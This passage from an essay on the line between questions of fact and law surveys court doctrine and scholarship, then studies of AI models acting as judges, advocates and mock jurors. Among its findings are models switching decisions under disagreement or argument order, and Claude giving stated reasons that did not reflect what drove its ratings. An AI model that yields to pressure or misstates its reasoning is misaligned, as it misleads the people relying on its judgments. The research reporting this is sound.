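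| Was an eye injury that blurred the victim's vision for two weeks a "serious bodily injury"? | Called it close and deferred to the trial judge |
| Did a law firm "regularly" collect debts? | Listed factors to consider and left the answer to the fact-finder |

Some cases need both steps. In a dispute between neighbors in Washington State, a court had to decide whether trees could be a "structure" put up out of spite. It ruled that they could be if planted in an artificial arrangement, a rule that would apply to any garden. It then deferred to the trial judge's finding that the cypresses were a spite structure and the poplars were not.

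The test also works for the crash. Whether drivers must always be able to stop within the distance they can see is a question of law, because the answer would apply to every driver on every road. If a court rejects that rule and keeps the standard of reasonable care, the fact-finder decides whether 45 was too fast on this bend in this rain.

Warner's approach avoids a problem he identified in 2005, when some lower courts were already asking whether a mixed question was "primarily" factual or legal. If a pedestrian trips on a sidewalk, the question of negligence looks mostly factual when the owner denies that there was a crack, but mostly legal when the owner admits the crack and denies any duty to warn about it. The standard of review would then vary from case to case. Kagan's opinion partly avoids this problem, because she classified arm's-length questions as a group rather than counting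 the disputes in Rabkin's case.

But the test leaves courts a lot of freedom. The court in the crosswalk case could have let fact-finders decide about ramps one at a time, and the court in the BB-gun case could have ruled that BB guns are always deadly weapons or never are. Warner accepts that no formula can determine when a rule needs more refinement. Judges also refine rules while they appear only to be checking the evidence. For example, when a Washington court held that an absence of 7 to 12 days was too short to show that a sex offender had given up his fixed residence, it told later courts something about what the statute meant. Warner's test is therefore good for identifying the choice a court is making, but it often doesn't determine which option the court should choose.

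### Reasonable answers in England, legal errors in Canada

English courts often face mixed questions when someone appeals from a tribunal and the statute allows appeals only on points of law. In *Edwards v Bairstow* (1956), two men bought a complete spinning plant without planning to use it and sold it in parts at a profit. They owed income tax if this was "an adventure in the nature of trade". The tax commissioners decided it was not.

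The House of Lords, then the highest court, overturned that decision. Lord Radcliffe explained that a court may step in if the tribunal has misstated the law, or if nobody who understood the law and acted properly could have reached the tribunal's conclusion on the facts it found. Otherwise the conclusion stands, even if the judges would have decided differently. This approach makes it less important to classify the question in advance, because a court can ask whether the answer was reasonable. The drawback is that two tribunals may lawfully reach opposite conclusions about the same transaction.

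*Brutus v Cozens* (1973) took deference further. Dennis Brutus, an anti-apartheid campaigner, had run onto a court at Wimbledon during a match involving a South African player, blown a whistle and handed out leaflets. The prosecution accused him of "insulting" behavior likely to cause a breach of the peace. The magistrates decided that he had not insulted anyone. A higher court disagreed and defined insulting behavior in a way that covered his protest, but the House of Lords restored the magistrates' decision. Lord Reid said that the meaning of an ordinary English word is not a question of law, and that magistrates should decide as sensible people whether behavior was insulting.

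In Warner's terms, the Lords declined to refine the rule. They could have ruled that disrupting a match does not, by itself, insult the spectators, which would have helped later protesters. Leaving the word undefined keeps the law close to ordinary speech, but one bench of magistrates might then convict someone for a protest that another bench would excuse. Such inconsistency is harder to accept in criminal law than in a tax dispute.

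The Supreme Court of Canada chose a different method in *Housen v Nikolaisen* (2002), the case about the missing warning signs on a country road. It placed mixed questions on a spectrum between fact and law. An appeal court must normally accept the trial judge's answer unless it contains a "palpable and overriding error", meaning an obvious mistake that affected the result. But if the appeal judges can separate a legal mistake from the rest of the answer, they correct it without deferring to the trial judge.

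The Court borrowed an example from an earlier case. Suppose the law requires a judge to consider four factors and the judge considers only three. The judge has in effect applied a different rule, which is a mistake of law, even if the judge states the correct one. In the cyclist's case, a judge who ignored the rain when deciding whether a speed of 45 was careless would have made this kind of mistake, but a judge who considered the rain and gave it too little weight usually would not have.

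Four of the nine Canadian judges disagreed with the majority about negligence. They thought that deciding whether someone met the standard of care usually involves setting a norm for other people, so appeal courts should generally decide it afresh. The majority replied, in effect, that most such decisions are too closely tied to their facts to guide anyone else. The four also thought that the trial judge had made palpable and overriding factual errors, including about what the municipality should have known, but the majority upheld the findings.

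### Asking who should decide

In *Miller v. Fenton* (1985), a case about whether a confession was voluntary, the U.S. Supreme Court came close to admitting that it labels mixed questions as fact or law according to who should answer them. Newman quotes its remark that choosing a label is "sometimes as much a matter of allocation as it is of analysis". The Court added that the choice had at times depended on which judge was better placed to decide.

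Judge William Norris made an influential attempt to guide that choice in a 1984 case about a search without a warrant. He thought that questions should stay with the trial court if they draw on its experience of "the mainsprings of human conduct", and go to the appeal court if they require judgment about the values behind legal principles. This distinction explains many cases but works badly for negligence, which requires both experience of how people behave and a judgment about how much risk they may impose on others.

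The judges in these cases relied on different considerations. The trial judge's knowledge of the evidence mattered most in *Lakeridge*, and the need for a constitutional right to mean the same thing everywhere mattered most in *Ornelas*. In *Urias-Orellana* the justices thought Congress had already made the choice. These considerations can conflict, and nobody has ranked them. A lawyer trying to predict how a court will treat a new mixed question therefore learns more by asking what the court would gain from keeping the decision for itself than by asking how factual the question sounds.

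Warner concedes that judges sometimes pick the standard that suits the result they want, though he believes most are trying to get the answer right. He thinks courts should allocate each kind of question once, give a reason for the choice, and apply it in every later case, whichever side it helps.

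## Whether the line between fact and law is real

If courts label mixed questions by asking who should answer them, they may do the same with easy questions. On this view, the speed of a car is a question of fact only because courts have decided to leave it to the jury.

### Allen and Pardo's argument

The best-known case against a real line between law and fact is *The Myth of the Law-Fact Distinction*, a 2003 article by the evidence scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo. They deny that law and fact differ in kind, in how people know about them, or in logic.

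Questions of law may not differ in kind from questions of fact. If the speed limit on the bend was 40, that is because some authority adopted that limit on a particular date, and the limit is as much a fact about the world as the speed of the car.

People also learn about law and fact in similar ways. Tillers (1988), in *The Value of Evidence in Law*, argued that a judge treats the words of a statute and committee reports as evidence of what the law means, and makes the best guess the evidence supports. He wrote the problem as *p*(*M*|*E*), the probability that a law has meaning *M* given evidence *E*. To those who think legal interpretation is more subjective, he replied that weighing evidence is subjective too, because there are several coherent theories of probability and neither logic nor observation can show which one a fact-finder should use.

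If the crash had happened in France, for example, an English court would treat the French rules of the road as a question of fact and hear expert witnesses on them. American federal courts once did much the same, but in 1966 they began treating foreign law as a question of law, even though nothing about French law itself had changed.

The obvious definitions of questions of fact and questions of law sort some questions incorrectly, which suggests that the difference between them is not a logical one. Defining questions of law as general questions would wrongly include how far cars skid on wet roads and exclude the meaning of a single patent. Defining questions of fact as purely descriptive would exclude whether a driver was careless, which juries decide. *Law, Facts, and Power* (Thornburg 2009) quotes Allen and Pardo's conclusion that "there is no algorithm for generating correct conclusions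 about which is which".

They think that the labels instead show who has authority to decide, and that courts allocate this authority for practical reasons. The allocation depends on three factors: the relationship between judge and jury, the conventional meanings of "law" and "fact", and whether the matter is of general importance or specific to one event. All three make the speed of the car a question of fact, because it concerns one car on one evening, people ordinarily call it a fact, and courts trust juries to decide it. Whether 45 was careless is also specific, and courts want a jury's judgment on it, but ordinary usage gives no clear answer. The factors conflict over how far cars skid, because this is a general matter but everyone would call it a fact.

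Much of the evidence for this account comes from court practice. Thornburg and Nunn's *Law, Fact, and Procedural Justice* (2021) lists similar questions that American courts classify or review differently.

| Treated as fact | Treated as law |
|---|---|
| Did a suspect consent to a search voluntarily? | Did a suspect confess voluntarily? |
| Did a driver take reasonable care? | Did the police have probable cause? |
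| How much money would compensate the victim? | Are the punitive damages excessive? |
| Did an employer intend to discriminate? | Did a publisher know that a statement was false? |

Nunn found a case that raised both questions about voluntariness. In 1994 Ronald Barbour drove to Washington to assassinate the president. Secret Service agents obtained a confession by promising him mental health treatment, and the next day, at a psychiatric facility, he agreed to let them search his apartment and car. The appeal court said that whether consent to a search is voluntary is a question of fact and, two sentences later, that whether a confession is voluntary is a question of law. It didn't explain why the two differ. Other distinctions are easier to defend. Whether punitive damages are excessive depends on a constitutional limit, while compensation depends mainly on the victim's losses.

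The argument works less well when a court makes new law. If judges are considering a rule that drivers must always be able to stop within the distance they can see, no evidence can show that the rule is already law, because they haven't adopted it yet. Tillers calls this the most powerful objection to his view. He replies that lawmakers still depend on evidence. For example, a legislator who would support a spending program only above a certain level of unemployment must find out how many people are unemployed.

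That is true, but choosing the level of unemployment that justifies the program is a different task from measuring unemployment. So finding out how things are still differs from deciding how they should be. Courts don't divide fact from law along this line, since jurors who call a driver careless are also partly deciding how people should drive.

### Attempts to save the distinction

Sevelin (2019), in *What about the non-legal facts*, objects that Allen and Pardo's practical account "does not add to the understanding". She develops a suggestion from their own article that the real contrast is between legal and non-legal facts. The speed limit would be a legal fact and the car's speed a non-legal one. This view accepts that law is part of the world but keeps a distinction that matters in court, where the two labels have different consequences. It helps less with carelessness, because someone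 must still choose whether to classify it as a legal or a non-legal fact.

In *Questions of Fact in the Practice of Law*, Kirgis (2004) replies to a companion article by Allen and Pardo. He accepts their critique as general legal philosophy but thinks they overlook how consistently judges use the terms "fact" and "law". He defines a question of fact as one that survives the judge's initial screening and requires inductive inferences, from evidence to a probable conclusion, about the events in dispute. He treats every other question as one of law. For example, a car's speed is a question of fact because jurors infer it from skid marks and testimony, but whether there is enough evidence of speeding to put before a jury is a question of law.

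Kirgis is probably right about most questions. The pairs in the table come from disputed cases, and nobody appeals over whether a car's speed is a question of fact. But his definition doesn't fit negligence well. A juror who decides that driving at 45 in the rain was careless is applying a standard as well as inferring what happened, yet courts usually leave that decision to the jury. The definition also doesn't fit the Bose loudspeaker case, where appeal judges decided for themselves what an engineer had known, although that was an inference about a past event.

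Smith (2009), in *The Analytic Distinction between Questions of Fact and Questions of Law*, proposes a test based on expertise. He starts from Coke's reply to King James I, who thought his own good reason qualified him to decide cases. Coke told him law needs an "artificial reason" learned through long study and experience. For Smith, a question of law requires legal knowledge or methods, while observation, inference or science can settle a question of fact. An engineer can work out a car's speed without knowing any law, but needs legal knowledge to say what duty drivers owe.

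The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, who reviewed Smith's paper, objected that this is circular, because one must already know what a question of law is to recognize legal expertise. Smith answers that an anthropologist from Mars could identify a society's courts, cases and legal traditions by watching how they work. This is a fair answer, but the Martian would be recording how a particular society has organized its disputes. That makes the line real in much the way that a society's offices and ranks are.

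Smith also rejects the view of Paul Craig, an English scholar of administrative law, that courts choose whichever label fits their wish to intervene. Smith thinks courts wish to intervene where they have expertise. If so, their choices aren't arbitrary. But expertise is a practical reason for giving someone authority, so Smith's explanation is close to what Allen and Pardo claim.

Smith's test also leaves carelessness unsettled. He thinks applying a legal rule to facts is generally a question of law, but applying an ordinary word is a question of fact. "Careless" is an ordinary word that also expresses a legal standard, and Smith says courts may treat a question that is really both as either one. He eventually extends "fact" to cover all non-legal questions, including some about the "evaluation of standards". A jury's judgment about whether the driver was careless could then count as a finding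 of fact just because the jury doesn't need a lawyer to make it. Even if Smith's line holds, it separates questions that need a lawyer from those that don't, without separating descriptions from judgments.

Endicott's own account concerns applying a word to settled facts. The question is one of law if the law requires a particular answer, and one of fact if a tribunal could reasonably decide either way. On this view, whether it is careless to drive at 90 round a blind bend in heavy rain would be a question of law, and whether it is careless to do so at 45 would probably be a question of fact. The account fits the English tax case in which a court could overturn only an unreasonable conclusion.

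It also fits an Australian case that Smith discusses. A landowner charged other people a weekly rate per head to graze their cattle and horses on about six hectares. He would owe lower local taxes if this was a "business", and the trial judge held that it was not. The High Court decided that the facts could not reasonably support that conclusion, so the judge had made an error of law.

Smith calls Endicott's account circular too, because a court must treat a question as legal before it can say that the law requires one answer. This seems wrong, because a judge can see that driving at 90 round the bend was careless before deciding what to call the question. Smith also objects that questions of fact often have just one right answer too, but this matters less, because Endicott is asking what the law requires once the facts are known. The more serious difficulty is that clear cases shade into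 unclear ones, and judges may disagree about whether driving at 60 is clearly careless.

Proctor (2026), in *Law and Fact in Administration*, accepts that the labels "law" and "fact" are conventions but defends a line between them based on authority. In her view, a decision-maker declares law only when describing a rule that an authorized lawmaker made, and any judgment that rule does not settle belongs to the fact-finder. Under this approach, the duty of reasonable care is law, and the jury decides whether driving at 45 was too fast.

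Proctor acknowledges that a rule can become so specific that it is indistinguishable from a verdict. Her example is tax guidance that describes the hours, duties and pay of Donna, a car salesperson, and concludes that she is an employee. As guidance it states the law, but in a real case with those facts the same words would decide the result. Judges could likewise announce that taking a blind bend at 45 in the rain is negligent. Because judges made most of the law of negligence, they can keep making the rule more specific until nothing is left for the jury to decide. Proctor's approach settles who decides once the rule gives no further guidance, but she takes no position on how to find that point.

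### How the labels move power

Thornburg thinks the Supreme Court used the labels to take power for judges in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). A man detained after the September 11 attacks sued senior officials over his treatment. The Court told judges to disregard any "conclusions" in a complaint, the document that begins a lawsuit, and ask whether the remaining factual allegations made the claim plausible. The complaint alleged that Attorney General John Ashcroft was the "principal architect" of a discriminatory policy, which the Court classed as a conclusion. It also alleged that he had approved holding detainees in highly restrictive conditions until the FBI cleared them, which the Court accepted as a factual allegation. Four of the nine justices thought it inconsistent to treat the two allegations differently.

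Thornburg places "car", "speeding", "careless" and "negligent" on a single scale. Even "car" is a conclusion, since it leaves listeners to infer the wheels and engine. If the cyclist's complaint says the driver was speeding, a judge could call this a conclusion and demand details. The cyclist may not have those details until the lawsuit gives her access to the car's data recorder, so a strict judge could end her case before she gets the evidence.

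Because sorting the allegations is itself a question of law, the ruling shifted power from juries to judges, and from trial judges to appeal judges. Thornburg adds that the Court avoided the public process for amending the civil rules, in which a committee consults lawyers and Congress can reject a change. Within six months, courts had cited *Iqbal* 3,312 times. The split among the justices is weaker evidence that there is no line between fact and law, since judges disagree about plain facts too. But Thornburg's account of who gains from the labels is convincing, whatever the justices' motives were.

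Rules written before a case begins can also take decisions away from the jury. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that people have a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission accuses them of fraud and seeks to fine them. Proctor points out that the agency's own regulations help define fraud, so the agency may already have settled some of what the jury would otherwise decide. Similarly, if a road authority could issue a binding rule that driving above 40 on wet bends is careless, the jury in the cyclist's case would lose its main decision.

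Deference can affect the findings themselves. *The Fact-Law Distinction* (Shahshahani, 2020) mathematically models trial and appeal courts that want different rules. In the model, disagreement between the courts changes how the trial court finds facts, but the effect doesn't steadily increase or decrease as the disagreement grows.

Nunn wants courts to discuss openly who should have the power to decide. He argues that they usually call a question law or fact because a particular decision-maker's answer would be more legitimate. In the crash case, a court would ask whose judgment of the driver's conduct would best secure procedural justice, instead of asking whether carelessness is a matter of fact. This would make courts give their real reasons, but it wouldn't end the disagreement, because a driver who fears sympathy for the cyclist and a cyclist who distrusts judges may disagree about which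 procedure is fair.

Courts cannot simply give up the labels "law" and "fact", because statutes often allow appeals only on questions of law, and judges need a workable way to identify them. In *What is a question of law?* (2014), Gageler, a member of Australia's High Court, describes five principles that a lower court had drawn from the cases, along with a qualification and a qualification to that qualification. He also takes seriously the criticism of some Australian judges, who had suggested that "law" and "fact" belong among what the legal scholar Julius Stone called "categories of meaningless reference". Stone meant that such words have a meaning but do not logically produce the decisions that courts base on them.

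### Three separate claims

People who call the line between fact and law a myth may mean that it is vague, that it is a matter of convention, or that findings of fact include value judgments. Each claim needs its own evidence and has different consequences for a system that relies on the line.

Thornburg's scale and Proctor's example of Donna show that the line is vague, but not that there is no distinction. As Smith points out, some microscopic organisms have features of both plants and animals, and people can still tell a plant from an animal. A system can tolerate some vagueness if it asks narrow questions and decides in advance who handles the doubtful ones. For example, "How many yards before the bicycle did he brake?" requires much less judgment than "Did he brake late?"

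The treatment of foreign law and the rulings on Barbour show that the labels "fact" and "law" are conventional. Scholars also disagree about what to call the judgments that fall between rule and fact. According to Proctor, Kenneth Culp Davis would call them questions of law and the law professor Jeffrey Pojanowski would call them questions of policy, while under her own formalist approach they are questions of fact. But how fast the car was going doesn't depend on who decides the question. Because the labels are conventional, calling a question "factual" isn't a sufficient reason to give it to a jury, an agency or an AI system. Whoever designs the system needs a further reason, such as accuracy or the right of ordinary people to judge conduct.

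The claim about values matters most to anyone who wants neutral findings. Smith describes the legal scholar Etienne Mureinik's older view that questions of law require value judgments, while questions of fact require perception and inference. Simon (2023), in *Value Judgments in Judicial Reasoning, and the Instability of the Fact-Law Distinction*, links such judgments to the instability of the line between fact and law.

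Values enter findings of fact partly by shaping which questions are asked. If nobody asks whether the town should have lit the bend, the findings will describe a crash for which only the driver and the cyclist could be to blame. Values also determine which facts are relevant. Smith argues that people need legal concepts to pick out the relevant facts from a potentially infinite number. The car's speed matters because the law makes careless drivers pay. If a public fund compensated every injured cyclist regardless of fault, the cyclist's claim would not depend on the car's speed.

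The standard of proof also depends on values, because setting it requires judging which mistakes are worse. A fact-finder can leave that judgment to others by reporting a probability instead of "proved" or "not proved".

These arguments show that values shape which findings a court makes and when it acts on them, but not that values should affect the answer to a narrow question. A juror who dislikes cyclists and one who cycles to work should give the same estimate of the car's speed if they have the same evidence and skill. If their feelings about cyclists make their estimates differ, at least one of them is making a mistake. But they could agree on the speed and disagree about whether it was careless without either misreading the evidence, because they may accept different levels of risk.

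A system can therefore separate estimates from judgments to a useful degree, but asking only for estimates doesn't make the whole process free of values, since people still have to choose the questions and the standard of proof. The parties also need a chance to propose more questions, because even an accurate list of answers can mislead if it omits a relevant fact, such as the street lighting.

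## How AI systems perform as judges and fact-finders

Most experiments on AI judges test them on questions of law, which a system separating fact from law would leave to people. Researchers give a set of settled facts to a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write text) and ask it what the law requires. Far fewer ask a model to work out what happened from conflicting evidence.

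### Kansas law or Nebraska law

In an experiment that the law professors Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann published in 2024, 61 U.S. federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to an invented car crash case. Beatrice Parker had been badly hurt while a friend was driving her. Her damages for pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life came to $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap.

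Which state's law applied depended on where the court sat. Wyoming courts follow a firm rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts use a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers took to mean the state where both friends lived. Some judges read that the accident happened in Kansas and the friends lived in Nebraska, while others read the reverse. The researchers also varied which friend deserved more sympathy, making eight versions.

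In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same documents to OpenAI's GPT-5, running each version 25 times. The model chose the law that Klerman and Spamann had classed as correct in all 200 runs, while the judges had done so 52 percent of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on the model or the judges.

This was a test of applying law to settled facts. The documents included findings of fact from a fictional judge who had stepped down, and these already covered the accident, where the friends lived and what Parker had lost, so GPT-5 had no witnesses to assess. Under Wyoming's rule, it only had to apply a clear instruction to one of these facts. South Dakota's standard posed a mixed question of law and fact.

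Of the seven other models that took the same test, only Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5.

| Decision-maker | Chose the law classed as correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run, apparently because it always chose the state where the friends lived, whatever rule the court followed. Newer models have superseded all of those in the table, so the low scores are a poor guide to current systems. The perfect scores are also limited evidence because, as Posner and Saran acknowledge, running one model 200 times is more like asking one person the same question repeatedly than like polling 200 judges.

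The judges' score is also hard to interpret. They applied the cap in 31 percent of their decisions, but the researchers thought the law required it in 46 percent. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to leave a seriously injured woman with a third of her damages. Others may have misread which state she lived in, which would be a mistake of fact.

Some of the judges' supposed errors may not have been errors. The legal commentary they received says only that the state where both parties live is "likely" to have the most significant relationship. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all happened there, and Posner and Saran are not sure that such a decision is wrong. GPT-5's lead was largest under South Dakota's standard, where the correct answer was most doubtful. Posner and Saran's figures imply that, if each version counts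 equally, judges chose the expected law about 45 percent of the time under that standard, compared with about 77 percent under Wyoming's rule.

### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran had already tested an older model, GPT-4o, on a harder case, based on the real appeal of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief whose support had helped Bosnian Serb forces that attacked civilians. The legal question was whether someone who aids a war crime must have "specifically directed" the aid towards the crime. Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given a version of the appeal to 31 federal judges and later to 91 law students.

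Half the participants received an earlier decision of the same tribunal that required specific direction and so favored overturning the conviction. The other half received one that did not require it. The researchers also replaced Perišić with one of two invented defendants, either a man who regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation or one who publicly ridiculed the tribunal.

An agreed statement and the trial court's judgment again supplied the facts. A participant who thought the law required specific direction still had to decide whether those facts showed it, but that is a mixed question of fact and law. GPT-4o had even less of the evidence than the judges did, because it worked from its own summary of the trial judgments. Those judgments ran to about 164,000 words, too many to fit in the model's input with the other materials.

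When the defendant was remorseful and the earlier decision supported his conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs. About 91 percent of the students did the same, but only 40 percent of the judges did. Across all versions, the judges were harder on the unrepentant defendant, while GPT-4o and the students treated the two defendants similarly.

Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o follows precedent, but it may also have had a general preference for affirming convictions. It upheld 98 percent of them when the earlier decision supported affirming, and their results imply that it still upheld roughly three-quarters when the earlier decision supported reversal. Departing from the earlier decisions isn't necessarily a legal error, since they were persuasive rather than binding.

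In 12 of 14 further tests, which used newer models, the model's decisions were also closer on average to the students' than to the judges'. The newer models were less consistently indifferent to sympathy. Sympathy influenced Llama 4 Scout, and at one setting Gemini 2.5 Pro was more likely to uphold the remorseful man's conviction.

Posner and Saran doubt that following the formal law so closely makes a good judge. Legal realists, who hold that judges do and sometimes should let morality and policy affect their decisions, would say that departing from a rule can prevent absurd or unpopular results. Posner and Saran also count GPT-4o's resemblance to students against it, because treating it as the better judge would imply that students judge better than professionals.

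That inference is weak, since students may be better at ignoring a defendant's character and still be worse judges overall. The realist defense also suits the damages cap better than the war-crimes appeal. A judge might reasonably think a cap unjust, but a man's regret after a war has little bearing on whether he helped commit crimes during it. The defense also applies only to normative conclusions. A judge who thinks a speed limit is too strict may have a reason to be lenient, but has no reason to find that the car was going slower than it was.

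### How much the better advocate matters

A judge should listen to argument without simply rewarding the more skillful lawyer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how models manage this, using 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judges, including some of the advocate models and some versions of the same model with more or less time to reason. Each read the facts, the legal issue and one argument from each side, and chose a winner.

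The stronger advocate model in a pair won between 58 and 70 percent of the time on average, depending on which model was judging. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and 90 percent of the time. Each advocate argued for both sides equally often on average, so it should have won about half the time if the quality of its arguments made no difference.

These figures do not show that the models judged badly, since experienced judges had split on the same cases and a good argument should have some influence. Suttle and Lillis found some evidence that legal content mattered as well as style. An advocate model did slightly better against itself when it could see the arguments lawyers had made in the real case than when it had only the facts.

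The order of the arguments is a better test, because it should not matter. The researchers reran the contests between the strongest and weakest advocates with the two sides in the opposite order. The best set-ups, both versions of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed their decision in 11 percent of cases, and the worst, a small OpenAI model with minimal reasoning, changed it in 58 percent. Some of this is ordinary inconsistency, since models given no arguments also varied from run to run, but for almost all of them reversing the order made a bigger difference. These contests had the clearest gap in quality, so closely matched arguments might produce even more reversals.

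Some models also changed their decisions when they appeared to face disagreement. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a large reasoning budget, read the facts and an argument against its earlier decision, it switched sides 11 percent of the time. When it could also see that decision, it switched 55 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 switched less often when it could see its earlier decision. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

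These were again disputes about law on settled facts, so the study doesn't show whether a model would put the car's speed at 50 rather than 35 because the cyclist had the better lawyer. The effect of order is still a concern, because a program might reach a different finding if it read the driver's account first rather than last. This is easy to check by running the same evidence in both orders.

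### Models as mock jurors

Jury consultants already sell software that claims to predict how jurors will react. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, compared three models with about 1,200 jury-eligible Americans. The title refers to an early test in which a model, asked to invent a realistic juror, produced Michael Scott, the manager in the television comedy *The Office*.

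Each participant read about a robbery trial in which one defendant, George, had confessed. In one version of the confession, he named his co-defendant, William. Other versions mentioned only "the other person", left a blank in place of William's name, or implicated him only in combination with the other evidence. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much the confession increased their likelihood of finding William guilty. The researchers then gave each model a participant's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education, and asked it to give that person's rating.

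| Model | Average error | Average tendency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 points | 0.04 too low |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 points | 0.81 too high |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 points | 2.34 too low |

The participants differed from their group's average by 2.03 points. A program that ignored the personal details and always gave the average human rating would therefore have been more accurate than all three models.

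Most of Claude's error came from the two vaguest confessions. It rated them just under 2 on average, while people rated them about 6. Claude pointed out that the unnamed accomplice could have been anyone. People presumably noticed that William was on trial with George. But people rated the vague confessions at least as highly as the clearer ones, while Claude distinguished sharply between them, so the human pattern is not obviously better. The robbery was invented, so there was no truth about William's guilt to compare with either set of ratings. The study measured how closely models resemble people, and an accurate fact-finder might resemble them less.

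Harrington and Stillwell also argue that identity determines the models' answers. When the confession named William, for example, GPT-4.1 gave a rating of 9 for all 46 Black participants. But it also gave a 9 for everyone whose education ended with a high school diploma and everyone in two income brackets. The more likely explanation is that it gave a 9 for nearly everybody. It still failed to reproduce the wide disagreement among real people, which matters to a lawyer who wants to know how a jury might split.

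These models are all out of date. The researchers report early signs that training a model on the participants' own answers brings its answers closer to theirs, but this would only make the model better at predicting jurors.

### Working from the evidence

The study that comes closest to fact-finding, *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), simulates whole trials adapted from 100 real Chinese civil cases. Language models play the plaintiff, the defendant and the judge through five stages, in which the parties present evidence, object to the other side's evidence and argue about liability. The judge model then writes a judgment, and a language model scores it against the real court's judgment.

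Holding a simulated trial improved the results slightly. With the Chinese model Kimi-K2.5 as judge, judgments averaged 5.19 after a trial and 5.11 when the model wrote them directly from the facts. Two other judge models gained about a third of a point each. The models improved most clearly at deciding which party was responsible and for how much of the harm.

Even after a simulated trial, the judge model normally received the facts the real court had established. Chen and colleagues changed one condition at a time on a smaller set of 30 cases.

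| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard simulation | 5.47 |
| Without the facts established by the real court | 4.95 |
| Without a search of the statutes | 5.09 |
| With the evidence in a different order | 5.09 |
| With a stronger plaintiff | 5.82 |
| With a stronger defendant | 4.91 |

Removing the established facts lowered the model's score more than removing the statutes did. This suggests that the model could not fully reconstruct the facts from the evidence and argument. But the score covers the whole judgment, so a lower score might reflect a wrong finding, a wrong sum or a poor legal explanation. Rearranging the evidence lowered the score by as much as removing the statute search. The order in which a court sees a contract and a receipt is not evidence of whether either is genuine, so a reliable fact-finder should be much less sensitive to it.

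The evidence is thin, however. Thirty cases is a small sample, Chen and colleagues report no margins of error, and Kimi-K2.5 was both the judge and the grader in the standard simulation. The comparison with a real judgment also assumes that the court got its facts right.

Accuracy is easier to test for predictions, because researchers can later compare them with what happened. Posner and Saran describe a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the law told judges to consider only whether a defendant was likely to flee. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a statistical program, not a language model, to estimate that risk from the information judges had. They calculated that using it could cut the number of people jailed before trial by 41.9 percent without any increase in crime. Such estimates require care, because nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have fled. But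 the study shows that a machine can clearly outperform judges on a narrow question whose answer researchers can check. How fast a car was going is another such question, if someone has measured the speed.

### The objection that machines cannot judge

Some legal scholars think that no test result could qualify an AI system as a judge. In their view, a judge needs the social skill to draw out and weigh people's evidence, the legal skill to apply general rules to messy circumstances, and the ability to justify the decision. A language model produces likely words without understanding the world they describe, so it may act in accordance with a rule without following it, a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. If this is a difference in kind, more data and computing power will not remove it.

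This is not a very convincing argument about fact-finding. It relies partly on a judge's ability to read people, which the lie-detection experiments mentioned earlier give reason to doubt, and many disputes depend on documents anyway. We also can't tell how often a system will be wrong just from its lack of understanding. An engineer can estimate speed from skid marks using a formula that has no understanding of cars. If understanding matters for accuracy, systems without it should make more mistakes, particularly in unusual cases, and researchers can look for those mistakes.

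The point about drawing out evidence is stronger. A judge who hears the bystander say 50 miles an hour can ask where she was standing and what she compared the speed with, but a program that reads a finished transcript depends on someone else having asked. Software could ask such questions itself, but none of these experiments tested how well it does so with live witnesses.

The objection also has some force when applied to reasons. In Harrington and Stillwell's study, Claude sometimes explained a low rating by saying that the juror was highly educated, but it gave equally low ratings for people with less education, so education evidently wasn't the cause. The reasons human judges give can mislead in the same way. None of the judges in the war-crimes experiment mentioned sympathy for the defendant, which had apparently influenced them. Written reasons are therefore an unreliable guide to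 how either kind of judge reached a decision. The remaining difference is that a human judge holds a public office and can be made to answer for the result, which matters most when the decision is about how people ought to behave.

### What arbitrators and courts allow

Parties can already choose to have an AI system help decide some private disputes. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that both sides agree to resolve using documents alone. The system summarizes the claims and evidence, and the parties can check the summary before the system assesses the merits and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft and issues the final award.

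This procedure puts a checkpoint between the facts and the law, but the system drafts conclusions on both rather than leaving either to people. The checkpoint may also leave factual disputes unresolved. A builder and a customer can agree that the summary describes their positions fairly but still disagree about whether the roof leaked, and the system must then assess whose evidence is better.

Public courts are more cautious. The proposed Rule 707 covers AI output that a party offers as evidence, but other rules limit how judges themselves may use AI. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, told the state's trial courts not to use AI tools to reach findings, grant relief or decide cases, which rules out AI fact-finders as well as AI judges.

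The European Union's AI Act allows AI systems meant to help a court in "researching and interpreting facts and the law" or in applying the law to particular facts, but classes them as high-risk. Their providers must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The Act's preamble states that a human must make the final decision. The version adopted in 2024 applied these requirements from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

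The Act therefore treats a program that estimates the car's speed for a judge much like one that advises whether the driver was careless. It exempts some narrow preparatory tasks, but probably not assessing evidence for a judge, because a finding about speed can decide the case.

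## Confining an AI evaluator to findings of fact

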